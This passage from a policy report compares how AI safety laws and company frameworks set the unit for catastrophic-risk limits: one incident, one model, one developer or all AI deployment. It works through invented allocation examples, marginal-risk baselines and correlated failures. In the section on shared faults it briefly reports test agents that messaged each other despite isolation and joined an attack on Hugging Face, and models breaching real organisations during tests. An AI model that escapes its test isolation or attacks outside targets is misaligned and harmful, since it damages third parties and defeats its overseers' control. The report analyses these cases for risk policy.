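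A regulator can get much of this benefit without a company limit by requiring a company that finds a serious fault at one site to check its other sites. The regulator also needs a way to warn other companies, because the manufacturer of a faulty valve probably sells it to several of them. In that case even the operator is too small a unit. The same would be true for an AI developer whose model other companies build into their products.

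For most industries, a regulator should therefore keep a binding limit for each site and use the company's total as a trigger, like BP's reporting line. If the total crossed a line scaled to the company's size, the company would have to explain which sites and shared faults were responsible and give the regulator a plan to reduce the risk. A merger that pushed the total over the line would lead to a review of the combined company but would not make any of its plants illegal.

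## Which unit AI laws and company frameworks use

California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic accidents involving AI, and twelve AI companies have published frameworks for preventing them. The laws set thresholds for the harm an accident causes, while the frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. None gives a yearly frequency at which such accidents would become intolerable, so none contains a societal risk limit like those for chemical plants. But they do use units, usually one incident or one model, and a regulator who later adds a frequency would probably start from those units.

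### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's law, SB 53, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of the following:

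- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

HSE's limit for industrial sites also uses 50 people, but it includes a frequency of once in 5,000 years. California's definition has a death toll and no frequency. The word "material" presumably excludes far-fetched scenarios, but a developer can't tell from it whether a yearly chance of one in 1,000 would count. (The two thresholds are also not quite comparable, because HSE's covers only deaths.)

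SB 53 specifies no frequency because it mainly requires developers to publish information. For that purpose, it has to identify the risks they must write about without setting how much risk is allowed.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up from many smaller events. Suppose a model carries out 1,000 separate cyberattacks in a year without human oversight, and each causes $2 million in losses. The total is $2 billion, but each attack causes only 0.2% of the damage the definition requires. The Flemish limit for chemical sites has the same gap, because it does not count accidents with fewer than ten deaths.

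An earlier draft used a wider unit. It covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If one gang had been behind all 1,000 attacks, a court might have treated them as one scheme. The legislature halved the casualty threshold and narrowed the unit, so the final version is stricter for one large accident but laxer for a long series of small ones.

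### One model, one developer

SB 53 treats the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification as part of one model, and counts them together toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for later improvements, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

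A developer can still train ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. Together they use nine times the threshold, but none is a frontier model. The legislature was aware of this kind of problem and noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

The law places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer cannot get below the threshold by moving its models into subsidiaries.

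The duties themselves use several units:

| Duty under SB 53 | Unit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developer | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | Each new or substantially modified model | At or before release |
| Send the state a summary of risk assessments for internal use | All of a large developer's frontier models | Normally every three months |
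| Report a critical safety incident | Incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| State report on incidents | All frontier developers | Yearly from 2027 |

The summary of internal use is the closest equivalent to BP's reports on its business units, because it covers all of a developer's models in one document. But a developer can describe each model's risk separately without adding the risks up.

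The state's yearly report is the closest thing to a national total. It will combine anonymised information about incidents from every developer, but it will cover only incidents that have already happened, which makes it a poor way to monitor rare disasters. If disasters happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first ten. SB 53 also doesn't set a number of incidents at which anyone has to act.

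### New York copies California's definition

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its threshold was then 100 deaths, twice California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

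The amendment removed most of the differences in units. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states now define catastrophic risk in the same way. The New York State Senate's text also has the $500 million threshold and the affiliate rule. New York requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours, and its annual incident report starts in 2028.

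The RAISE Act divides the cost of running the office that administers it among large developers, each of which pays a pro rata share, but it does not divide risk in a similar way. A large developer must file a statement with its name and main owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years. The office will therefore know how many large developers there are, which is part of what a regulator must know before it can divide a total risk limit among them.

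### The European safety margin

The EU's AI Act also uses the model as its unit. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The developer must then assess and reduce the risk from that model and report serious incidents.

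The Act's Code of Practice gives more detail. As Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers that follow the Code need criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and must add a safety margin. The margin allows for several kinds of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the tests may fail to bring out everything it can do;
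- users may find a way around the safeguards.

This margin resembles the reserve a chemical company keeps for accident scenarios its engineers have missed. But all three errors concern the developer's own model, so the margin does not cover the risk from other developers' models.

The Code also has sample formats for a risk estimate. One combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros but includes no time period, so a developer could report a 1% chance of €1 billion in damage without specifying whether that means 1% a year or 1% over the time the model is in use.

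### One capability at a time

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "posed by a model or system" would be intolerable. Twelve companies have since published frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A company tests whether its model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and if it can, the company must apply certain safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a practical approach, because testing a capability is much easier than estimating a risk. But capability tests don't measure how many people want to misuse the model or how well society can defend itself, which also affect the risk.

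The unit in these frameworks is therefore smaller than a model. Each capability has its own threshold, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies tend to accept or reject each risk separately, without explaining how they would judge the total risk. A model just below the thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action would pass all three tests. Scenario targets at chemical sites have the same weakness.

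The table compares the laws with the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. Some companies have revised theirs since, including Anthropic in February 2026.

| Text | Unit | Harm it covers | Nearest thing to a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | One incident involving a frontier model | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Yearly reports on past incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk from a model | Depends on the developer's criteria | Reports of serious incidents |
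| OpenAI | Each capability of a model | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Each capability of a model | Catastrophic harm, without a number | None |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Each capability of a model | "Severe harm", without a definition | None |
| xAI | Misuse of its models | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion | None |

The amounts of harm differ widely. A death toll of 500 from an accident would be ten times California's threshold but too low to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

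None of the twelve companies defines the most risk it will accept by combining the severity of an accident with a probability. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Nearly all the others scored below 10%. No company documents how it chose its tolerance.

These scores deserve some caution. Stelling and her co-authors did the work at SaferAI, which had published the risk management framework they used as the standard. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its own framework. A company with good internal practices could score badly because it published little about them. But the main finding for this report, that the probabilities are missing, doesn't depend much on how generous the grading was.

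### Limits borrowed from aircraft and tunnels

Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to add limits on the risk itself. In their example, the chance that cybercriminals use "an AI system" to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A company would use this limit to help set its capability thresholds. They advise against making the limit a strict rule for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

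A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios account for less of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three. A launch with a risk of 90 in a million from debris alone would have failed under the old limits but can pass under the new one.

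For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a 12-month period, which suits a company's yearly planning. But they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month limit could miss the harm. They also think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers have customers everywhere.

Their comparisons with other industries show how easily the unit can be overlooked. They cite a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues (2020) of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The maximum acceptable frequency is one in 10,000 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but one in a billion a year under a Swiss limit. The Swiss limit appears 100,000 times stricter. But the British figure matches the Canvey line for a whole community, while the Swiss figure matches the line for 100 metres of road tunnel. A ten-kilometre tunnel has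 100 such sections, so the limit for the whole tunnel is one accident in ten million years. That is still 1,000 times stricter than the British limit, but a regulator choosing a limit for AI from this list could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

A figure from aviation raises a similar problem. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the American limit for catastrophic aircraft accidents as one per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 plane-years. In the European guidance, however, that figure applies to each of about 100 failure conditions, not to a whole aircraft. The American rule also refers to "failure conditions", so it probably works the same way. Applying the figure to a whole AI model would then be about 100 times stricter than what aviation regulators require of a whole aircraft.

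### Society's tolerance in each developer's hands

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the "aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems". They think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. Since no regulator has done so for AI, they ask each developer to set a tolerance in the meantime, after consulting the public.

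This changes the unit without changing the number. A developer that takes the definition literally would work out how much AI risk society accepts and then allow itself that whole amount. If ten developers did this, society could face up to ten times the risk it accepts. HSE's change of unit after Canvey Island had the same effect.

Campos and colleagues' example has the same ambiguity. It allows at most a 10% chance each year that "an LLM" (a large language model, such as those behind chatbots) helps someone damage critical infrastructure. If "an LLM" means any LLM, this is a national or even global limit. If it means the developer's own model, and ten models with independent risks each just meet the limit, the chance that at least one enables such an attack is 65% a year.

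The choice of unit also affects safeguards. Under the framework, a developer uses its risk tolerance to work out how effective its safeguards must be once a model reaches a given capability level. If the developer starts from society's whole tolerance instead of a share of it, it will end up with weaker safeguards, even if it does every later step correctly.

There is a good argument for asking developers anyway. Campos and colleagues note that developers already choose a tolerance implicitly whenever they decide that their safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can't see it. If every developer published its tolerance as a probability and an amount of harm for each year, anyone could add up the figures, even without a regulator. A developer could make its figure much more useful by specifying whether the figure covers one model or the whole company, and how many other developers it assumed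 there would be.

### Clauses about competitors

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge the risk its model adds, given the models that other companies have already released. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses, or thresholds with a similar effect, in several frameworks:

- Anthropic's May 2025 version covers the case where another developer's model has dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it might lower the safeguards it requires.
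- OpenAI has a clause that also lets it compare its safeguards with its competitors' practices.
- Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company use its marginal risk relative to competitors to justify releasing a model. Version 2.0 had no such provision.
- Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat.

If two companies' models can both carry out the same attack, neither enables it uniquely, so a threshold worded like Meta's would not apply to either model.

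Developers have a reasonable case for these clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, withholding another model with the same capability protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Cyberattacks also happened long before AI, and it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all cybercrime, so Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in such risks.

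Another precedent is a European transport principle, described by Ziosi and colleagues, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. This works best when the new system replaces an old one, as when a new train takes over from an old train on the same line. But a new AI model is often available alongside earlier models, so its risk may add to theirs.

The main objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Each developer compares its model with a world that already includes everyone else's, finds that it adds little risk, and releases it. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows undetected. HSE had the same problem with proposals to build near hazardous plants.

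Koessler and colleagues describe an even worse version, in which developers may count the models they expect from competitors. Each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and all of them could exceed a level of risk that none would have chosen alone.

Developers don't agree on a baseline either. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models as baselines. The same model could add almost no risk compared with a rival released last month but a great deal compared with the world of 2022.

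California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a better baseline for one kind of harm. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot, and the baseline doesn't rise when another company releases a model. The rule covers only information, and the law doesn't forbid developers to include marginal-risk clauses in their own frameworks. The amended RAISE Act has the same exclusion.

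### Pausing only with a lead

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its framework, which no longer commits the company to pause on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining the change publicly and at length, while they say revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind weakened commitments without clear justification.

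A developer's lead is a reasonable factor in deciding whether it should pause. If a developer without a lead pauses, a less careful competitor may overtake it, leaving the public with a similar model and weaker safeguards. A developer with a large lead can stop for a few months and still be ahead when it resumes.

Applied to a whole industry, however, the rule would rarely lead to a pause. If a significant lead means being well ahead of every competitor, at most one developer can have one at any time. In a close race nobody would have to pause, even if the total risk were far above what the public would accept. The rule depends on the gap between developers, which can stay the same while all of them become more dangerous.

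The developers could solve this by agreeing to pause together, and Stelling and colleagues think some form of coordination may be necessary. But someone would have to decide when the total was too high. A single developer can't do this well, because it knows little about its competitors' unreleased models and has an interest in the answer. The best candidates so far are probably the state offices in California and New York, which will receive confidential risk summaries from every large developer their laws cover. Neither law requires them to combine those summaries into an estimate of the total, but New York's office can recommend changes to the law in its yearly report and could ask for that task there.

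## Working out a limit for a model, a developer and all AI deployment

Even if the state offices in California and New York added up the developers' risks, they would have no overall limit to compare the total with and no rule for dividing one. An invented example shows what both would involve. Suppose governments agree that AI may cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths no more than once in 10,000 years, anywhere in the world. Five developers each have four models in service. (The frequency is the one that the 1992 Canvey line allows for 1,000 deaths in a single locality. Nobody has proposed it for AI.)

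The limit for all AI deployment is 100 events per million years. With equal shares, each of the five developers gets 100/5 = 20, or 2 in 100,000 a year. Each of a developer's four models gets 20/4 = 5, or 5 in a million a year. The table shows what happens if a government applies the whole limit to a smaller unit by mistake.

| The limit of 100 applies to | Allowed for each model | Worldwide total | Chance of an event in a century |
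|---|---|---|---|
| All AI deployment | 5 | 100 | 1% |
| Each developer | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Each model | 100 | 2,000 | 18% |

The governments would also have to define "cause". Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. They add that a limit could cover only direct effects, which would include an attack by someone who misused a model but not harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

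### A sixth developer and a longer product list

If a sixth developer arrives with four models and the total stays at 100, each developer's share falls from 20 to 16.7. Every existing model must become 17% less risky, although nothing about it has changed. If the regulator keeps the existing shares at 20 and gives the newcomer the same, the worldwide total rises to 120.

Suppose instead that one of the original five developers goes from four models to eight. The result depends on which figure the regulator holds fixed.

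| Rule | Each model of the growing developer | Growing developer's total | Each other developer | Worldwide total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share for each developer | 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Fixed limit for each model | 5 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Worldwide limit redivided among all models | 4.2 | 33 | 17 | 100 |

The third rule keeps the total constant but gives the developer a larger share for releasing more models, which leaves less for its competitors. The competitors would probably respond by releasing more models too. A fixed share for each developer avoids this, because a company that wants to release eight models has to make each of them safer.

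Eight models is a realistic number. Anthropic introduced at least eight between February and September 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.6 in February, then Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, all of which appear in the comparison of company thresholds by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*;
- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, described in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026);
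- Opus 5 in July, when the ARC Prize Foundation published its test results in *Claude Opus 5* (2026);
- Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

With a limit of 5 for each model and no limit on the number of models, the developer's eight models could together reach 40, twice its share. If five developers each added eight models a year and withdrew none, the permitted total would rise by 200 every year. After five years, the new models could together cause an event with 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years on average, even if every model complied. This is a worst case, since companies retire old models and replace them with some of the new ones. But a limit for each model caps the total only if someone also limits the number of models in service.

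The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one model. If 1,000 companies each adapt the same model to their own products, and each version gets its own allowance of 5 events per million years, the permitted total is one event every 200 years. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little guidance on where one model ends and another begins, and no standard way to list the models and other components an AI product depends on.

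### Shares by usage or by capability

The five developers probably differ in size, so equal shares would suit some much better than others. The table divides the limit of 100 in two other ways, again with invented figures. Developer E has few users but one of the most capable models.

| Developer | Equal shares | By usage | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 25 |
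| C | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| E | 20 | 3 | 25 |

Usage, like throughput at a chemical site, is easy to measure and roughly follows the benefit people get from a model. But it is a poor guide to the risk from a developer like E, because a single user may be enough to carry out an attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that legal thresholds based on a developer's characteristics could miss small companies with influential models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

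Usage by customers also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that these are often the most capable versions and among the least regulated. He proposes a score that covers them:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model confined to one laboratory would score almost zero because its reach is almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any sufficiently capable model. He also wants the score recalculated whenever a company connects the model to more systems.

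Mehta uses the score to decide how many safeguards a model needs, not to divide a risk limit. Dividing the limit in proportion to capability would give the largest allowance to the model that could do the most damage. A developer might deserve that allowance if its model also brings the largest benefits, but capability tests don't measure benefits. Giving capable models the same allowance as weaker ones is safer, because the capable models would then need better safeguards to comply, as they would under Mehta's scoring.

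### Models that nobody can withdraw

So far each developer controls its own models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up that control, because anyone can then copy the model, train it further and remove its safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor to account for how it is released. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower when the developer restricts access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. If the factor for open weights were 3, a model that just met its limit of 5 on the developer's servers would have a risk of 15 once its weights were public.

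A developer can shut down a hosted model when the worldwide total gets too high, but nobody can recall every copy of an open one. A regulator could therefore count an open model's risk towards the limit permanently. If developers released five open models a year, each with a risk of 1 per million years, their combined risk would reach the worldwide limit after 20 years. The regulator could count less risk as people stop using old models or build better defences, but it would need evidence of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that the developer may not have this evidence, especially for open models, and that governments may need other ways to monitor the market.

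Companies that run copies of an open model on their own servers could each hold a share of the model's risk allowance, because they can at least switch off their own copies. That leaves out people who run the model privately. The only point of control over their use is the original release, so the developer would have to estimate the risk from every later use before publishing the weights.

### When copies of one model fail together

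A developer may run millions of copies of one model. They all have the same weights, so a fault in one is usually present in all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single unusual input could make every agent built on the same model fail at once. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with little supervision.)

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested how often pairs of agents fail together, over 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. If each agent fails at 10% of its tasks, both would fail at 1% if their failures were independent, but at about 9.5% with this overlap.

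Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent works with the first agent's output. But the link weakened significantly when the second agent used a different model, which suggests that shared weights are part of the cause. The tasks were also ordinary, so the 90% figure is little evidence about catastrophes.

In the one documented case on a larger scale, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated. They therefore influenced each other, so shared weights can't be the whole explanation for why so many joined.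 About 500 agents did not join, which shows that similar agents don't always behave alike.

A limit for each copy of a model would be unsafe because copies can fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each control a machine that could kill one person, and each has such an accident once in 10,000 years on average. If the copies fail separately, one person dies every ten years on average, and no accident comes near 1,000 deaths. If they always fail together, 1,000 people die at once every 10,000 years on average. Expected deaths are the same in both cases, but in the second, this one model uses up the entire worldwide limit.

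The regulator should therefore treat all copies of a model as one installation and include their joint failures in the model's risk. With a steep criterion line (a = 2), common-cause failures breach a limit summed over n copies once they make up 1/n of all failures. For a million copies that share is one in a million, and no test could show that the actual share is that small.

### Faults that several developers share

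Models from different developers are more alike than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance, and concludes that counting providers may overstate how independent the models are. Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that giving a second agent a model from a different company would help more than giving it a different model from the same company, but they found no significant further benefit.

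A deliberate attack can exploit this similarity. In Mehta's example, someone discovers a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, on one company's system. The same jailbreak may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

Developers' risk estimates can also depend on the same tests. Anterola and colleagues compare models using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. If the simulated network is much easier or harder to attack than a real one, the estimates for both companies will be wrong in the same direction.

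The tests themselves can be dangerous. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test too. If several developers use the same outside evaluator, one mistake in its set-up could release agents from all of them. A regulator that assumes the developers' risks are independent would miss such an event, much as a regulator that studies three reactors separately can miss a tsunami that hits all three.

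The worldwide limit in the example doesn't capture this danger well, because it applies to only one death toll. Suppose each of the 20 models has 5 events per million years that each kill 1,000 people. The table compares separate events with joint ones, using two criterion lines that both pass through the worldwide limit at 1,000 deaths.

| | Models fail separately | All 20 fail together |
|---|---|---|
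| Events per million years | 100 | 5 |
| Deaths in each event | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Limit at that toll, a = 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Limit at that toll, a = 2 | 100 | 0.25 |

If the governments count only events with 1,000 or more deaths, joint failures seem to make AI 20 times safer. With the steeper line, the same failures exceed the limit by a factor of 20. Governments that worry about a fault common to the whole industry therefore need to set a limit at several death tolls and choose the value of *a* explicitly.

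### Five models and one attack

Marginal risk causes a different problem, even if no model has a fault. Suppose each of the five developers has a model that enables the same attack, which would kill more than 1,000 people. The attack happens 500 times per million years if at least one of these models is available, and never otherwise. The actual total is therefore 500, five times the worldwide limit, but the risk attributed to each model depends on the baseline.

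| Baseline | Risk each model adds | Sum for all five |
|---|---|---|
| The other four models are available | 0 | 0 |
| No AI models are available | 500 | 2,500 |
| Only earlier models are available | 500 for the first, 0 for the rest | 500 |
| Average over every possible order of release | 100 | 500 |

With the first baseline, each developer can truthfully report that its model adds nothing. The but-for test gives the same answer, because the attack would have happened even if any one of the models had not been available. The risk disappears only if all five developers act.

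The second baseline overstates the total fivefold, but it at least shows each developer that there is a problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of baseline. It estimates how often a type of harm would happen without language models, mainly from historical rates and incident reports, and then how much the models add. Like California's exclusion of public information, this baseline doesn't rise with each release. However, it doesn't apply in the same way to AI systems that escape human control, because such events have no historical rate.

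The third baseline gives the right total but assigns all of it to whichever developer released its model first and none to the four that followed.

The average in the last row is called the Shapley value in game theory. A given model comes first in one fifth of the possible orders, adding 500 in those and nothing in the others, so it averages 100. Each developer would then be at five times its share of 20. If one developer blocked the attack with safeguards, its figure would fall to zero and the other four would rise to 125 each. This is probably the fairest rule, because it rewards the careful developer and the figures still add up to 500, but applying it requires someone to know what every model can do.

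In practice the models would differ, and each could add a little risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk. If each release were allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, the total could more than double after eight releases and be almost ten times as high after 24. The paper also rules out comparing a new open-weight model with the developer's previous one, calling this a slippery slope. Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the added risk in absolute terms, which would avoid exponential growth, although the total would still rise with every release.

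### Four ways to control the total

The most direct remedy is a central regulator, which Mehta models on the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to watch for risks building up across many banks. Developers would send standard reports to a government clearinghouse, which would combine their scores and look for problems common to several companies. If the combined score rose quickly, safeguards would tighten across the industry. The developers whose failure would do the most damage would face stricter requirements based on the whole company's footprint.

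The banking precedent is useful for a worldwide limit because it doesn't need a world regulator. An international committee sets the standards and each country enforces them. But Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, since the American agencies he has in mind can't force companies to report. His score also measures autonomy and reach against the current industry leader. If every model became twice as autonomous, the autonomy part of the score wouldn't change, so the combined score could understate how much the risk had grown.

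The regulator could reserve shares for new developers. If it keeps 20 of the 100 in reserve, the five existing developers get 16 each and each model gets 4. A sixth developer can then receive 16 without affecting anyone else, but a seventh would find only 4 left. A reserve postpones the conflict between existing and new developers, and existing developers have to accept a 20% smaller share from the start.

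A developer could divide its own share further. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes setting a risk budget for each component of an AI system and updating the estimates continually as the system operates. This could help an engineer find the component responsible for most of a model's risk. But it measures expected harm, which is no better than potential loss of life at showing the risk of disasters.

Tradable allowances would let a developer that can reduce its risk cheaply sell part of its share to one that can't. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such allowances for the computing power that companies use to run AI for consumers, to save energy. It contrasts this with credit schemes, which give each company a baseline but set no overall cap, so total emissions can still rise as an economy grows. Similarly, if each model has its own risk limit, total risk can still rise as more models are deployed.

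Trading risk allowances suits AI better than chemical plants in one way. If one chemical company sells its allowance to another, the danger moves from one town to another. The risk from a model used worldwide isn't concentrated in one place, so a trade between developers would often leave everyone's risk about the same. But risk is harder to measure than computing operations, because a regulator can't count disasters that haven't happened. A developer could therefore make money by underestimating its own risk and selling the allowance it appears not to need.

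Joint liability would apply after an attack. If any of five models could have enabled it, all five developers would share the cost of compensation, and none could avoid paying by blaming the others. Each would have a reason to check its competitors' safeguards as well as its own. But the damage could easily exceed what the companies can pay, and an open-weight developer in another country might pay nothing.

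Insurance could cover part of the gap, though neither it nor liability sets a ceiling on total risk. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), insurers would have to price AI risk and could transfer some of it through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. An insurer that covers several developers would also have a reason to estimate their joint risk. According to the same paper, such a market still needs legal, regulatory and scientific advances.

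Of the four remedies, only a central regulator can work without the others. Reserved shares and trading both need someone to set the total and check the estimates, and joint liability would be most useful for risks the regulator had missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no established way to check even a single developer's decision to accept a risk before the developer releases a model.

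### How far current estimates could support a number

Experience alone can't show that a model meets a limit of 5 in a million a year. Even if no events occurred, it would take about 600,000 model-years to be 95% confident that the true frequency is below the limit. With twenty models, that would take 30,000 years. The regulator would have to rely on calculation, as nuclear regulators do, but without the decades of data they have on how often each part of a reactor fails.

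Anterola and colleagues tried to make such calculations. For cyberattacks, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracted what that product would be without AI. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional damage.

This figure depends on an estimate that all cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The additional damage scales with that estimate, so it could be between about $14 billion and $136 billion even if every other input is right. Many of those inputs are assumptions. The analysts also assume that AI doesn't help defenders, although they show that even a complete defence against the most common attacks would leave $18 billion of additional damage.

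The estimate would not answer the question in the example anyway, because about 73% of the damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, which individually rarely come close to a catastrophe.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information for the early stages, while some of the later and most consequential stages have no agreed test. If the estimates for two stages could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100. A model estimated to be at its limit of 5 could then actually pose five times the risk allowed worldwide.

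There is therefore a good case that numerical limits are premature. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate. A strict limit would also give a developer a reason to produce a low estimate, and a precise figure could make a biased guess look scientific. They suggest asking different experts to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single person controls the result.

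Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for cyber capabilities that doesn't rely on their own damage figures. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time, under fixed test conditions. This is much easier to check than a frequency. But two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The threshold also applies to one model at a time, so it doesn't limit total risk.

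A provisional limit could still be useful if exceeding it leads to more scrutiny rather than an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or regulator, or carry out more tests. In the example, a model with an estimated risk above 5 in a million would get a closer look, and so would a developer above 2 in 100,000. Governments could also agree now on whether a limit covers one model, one developer or all AI deployment. They don't need a reliable estimate of AI risk to make that choice, which changes the permitted risk by a factor of up to 20.
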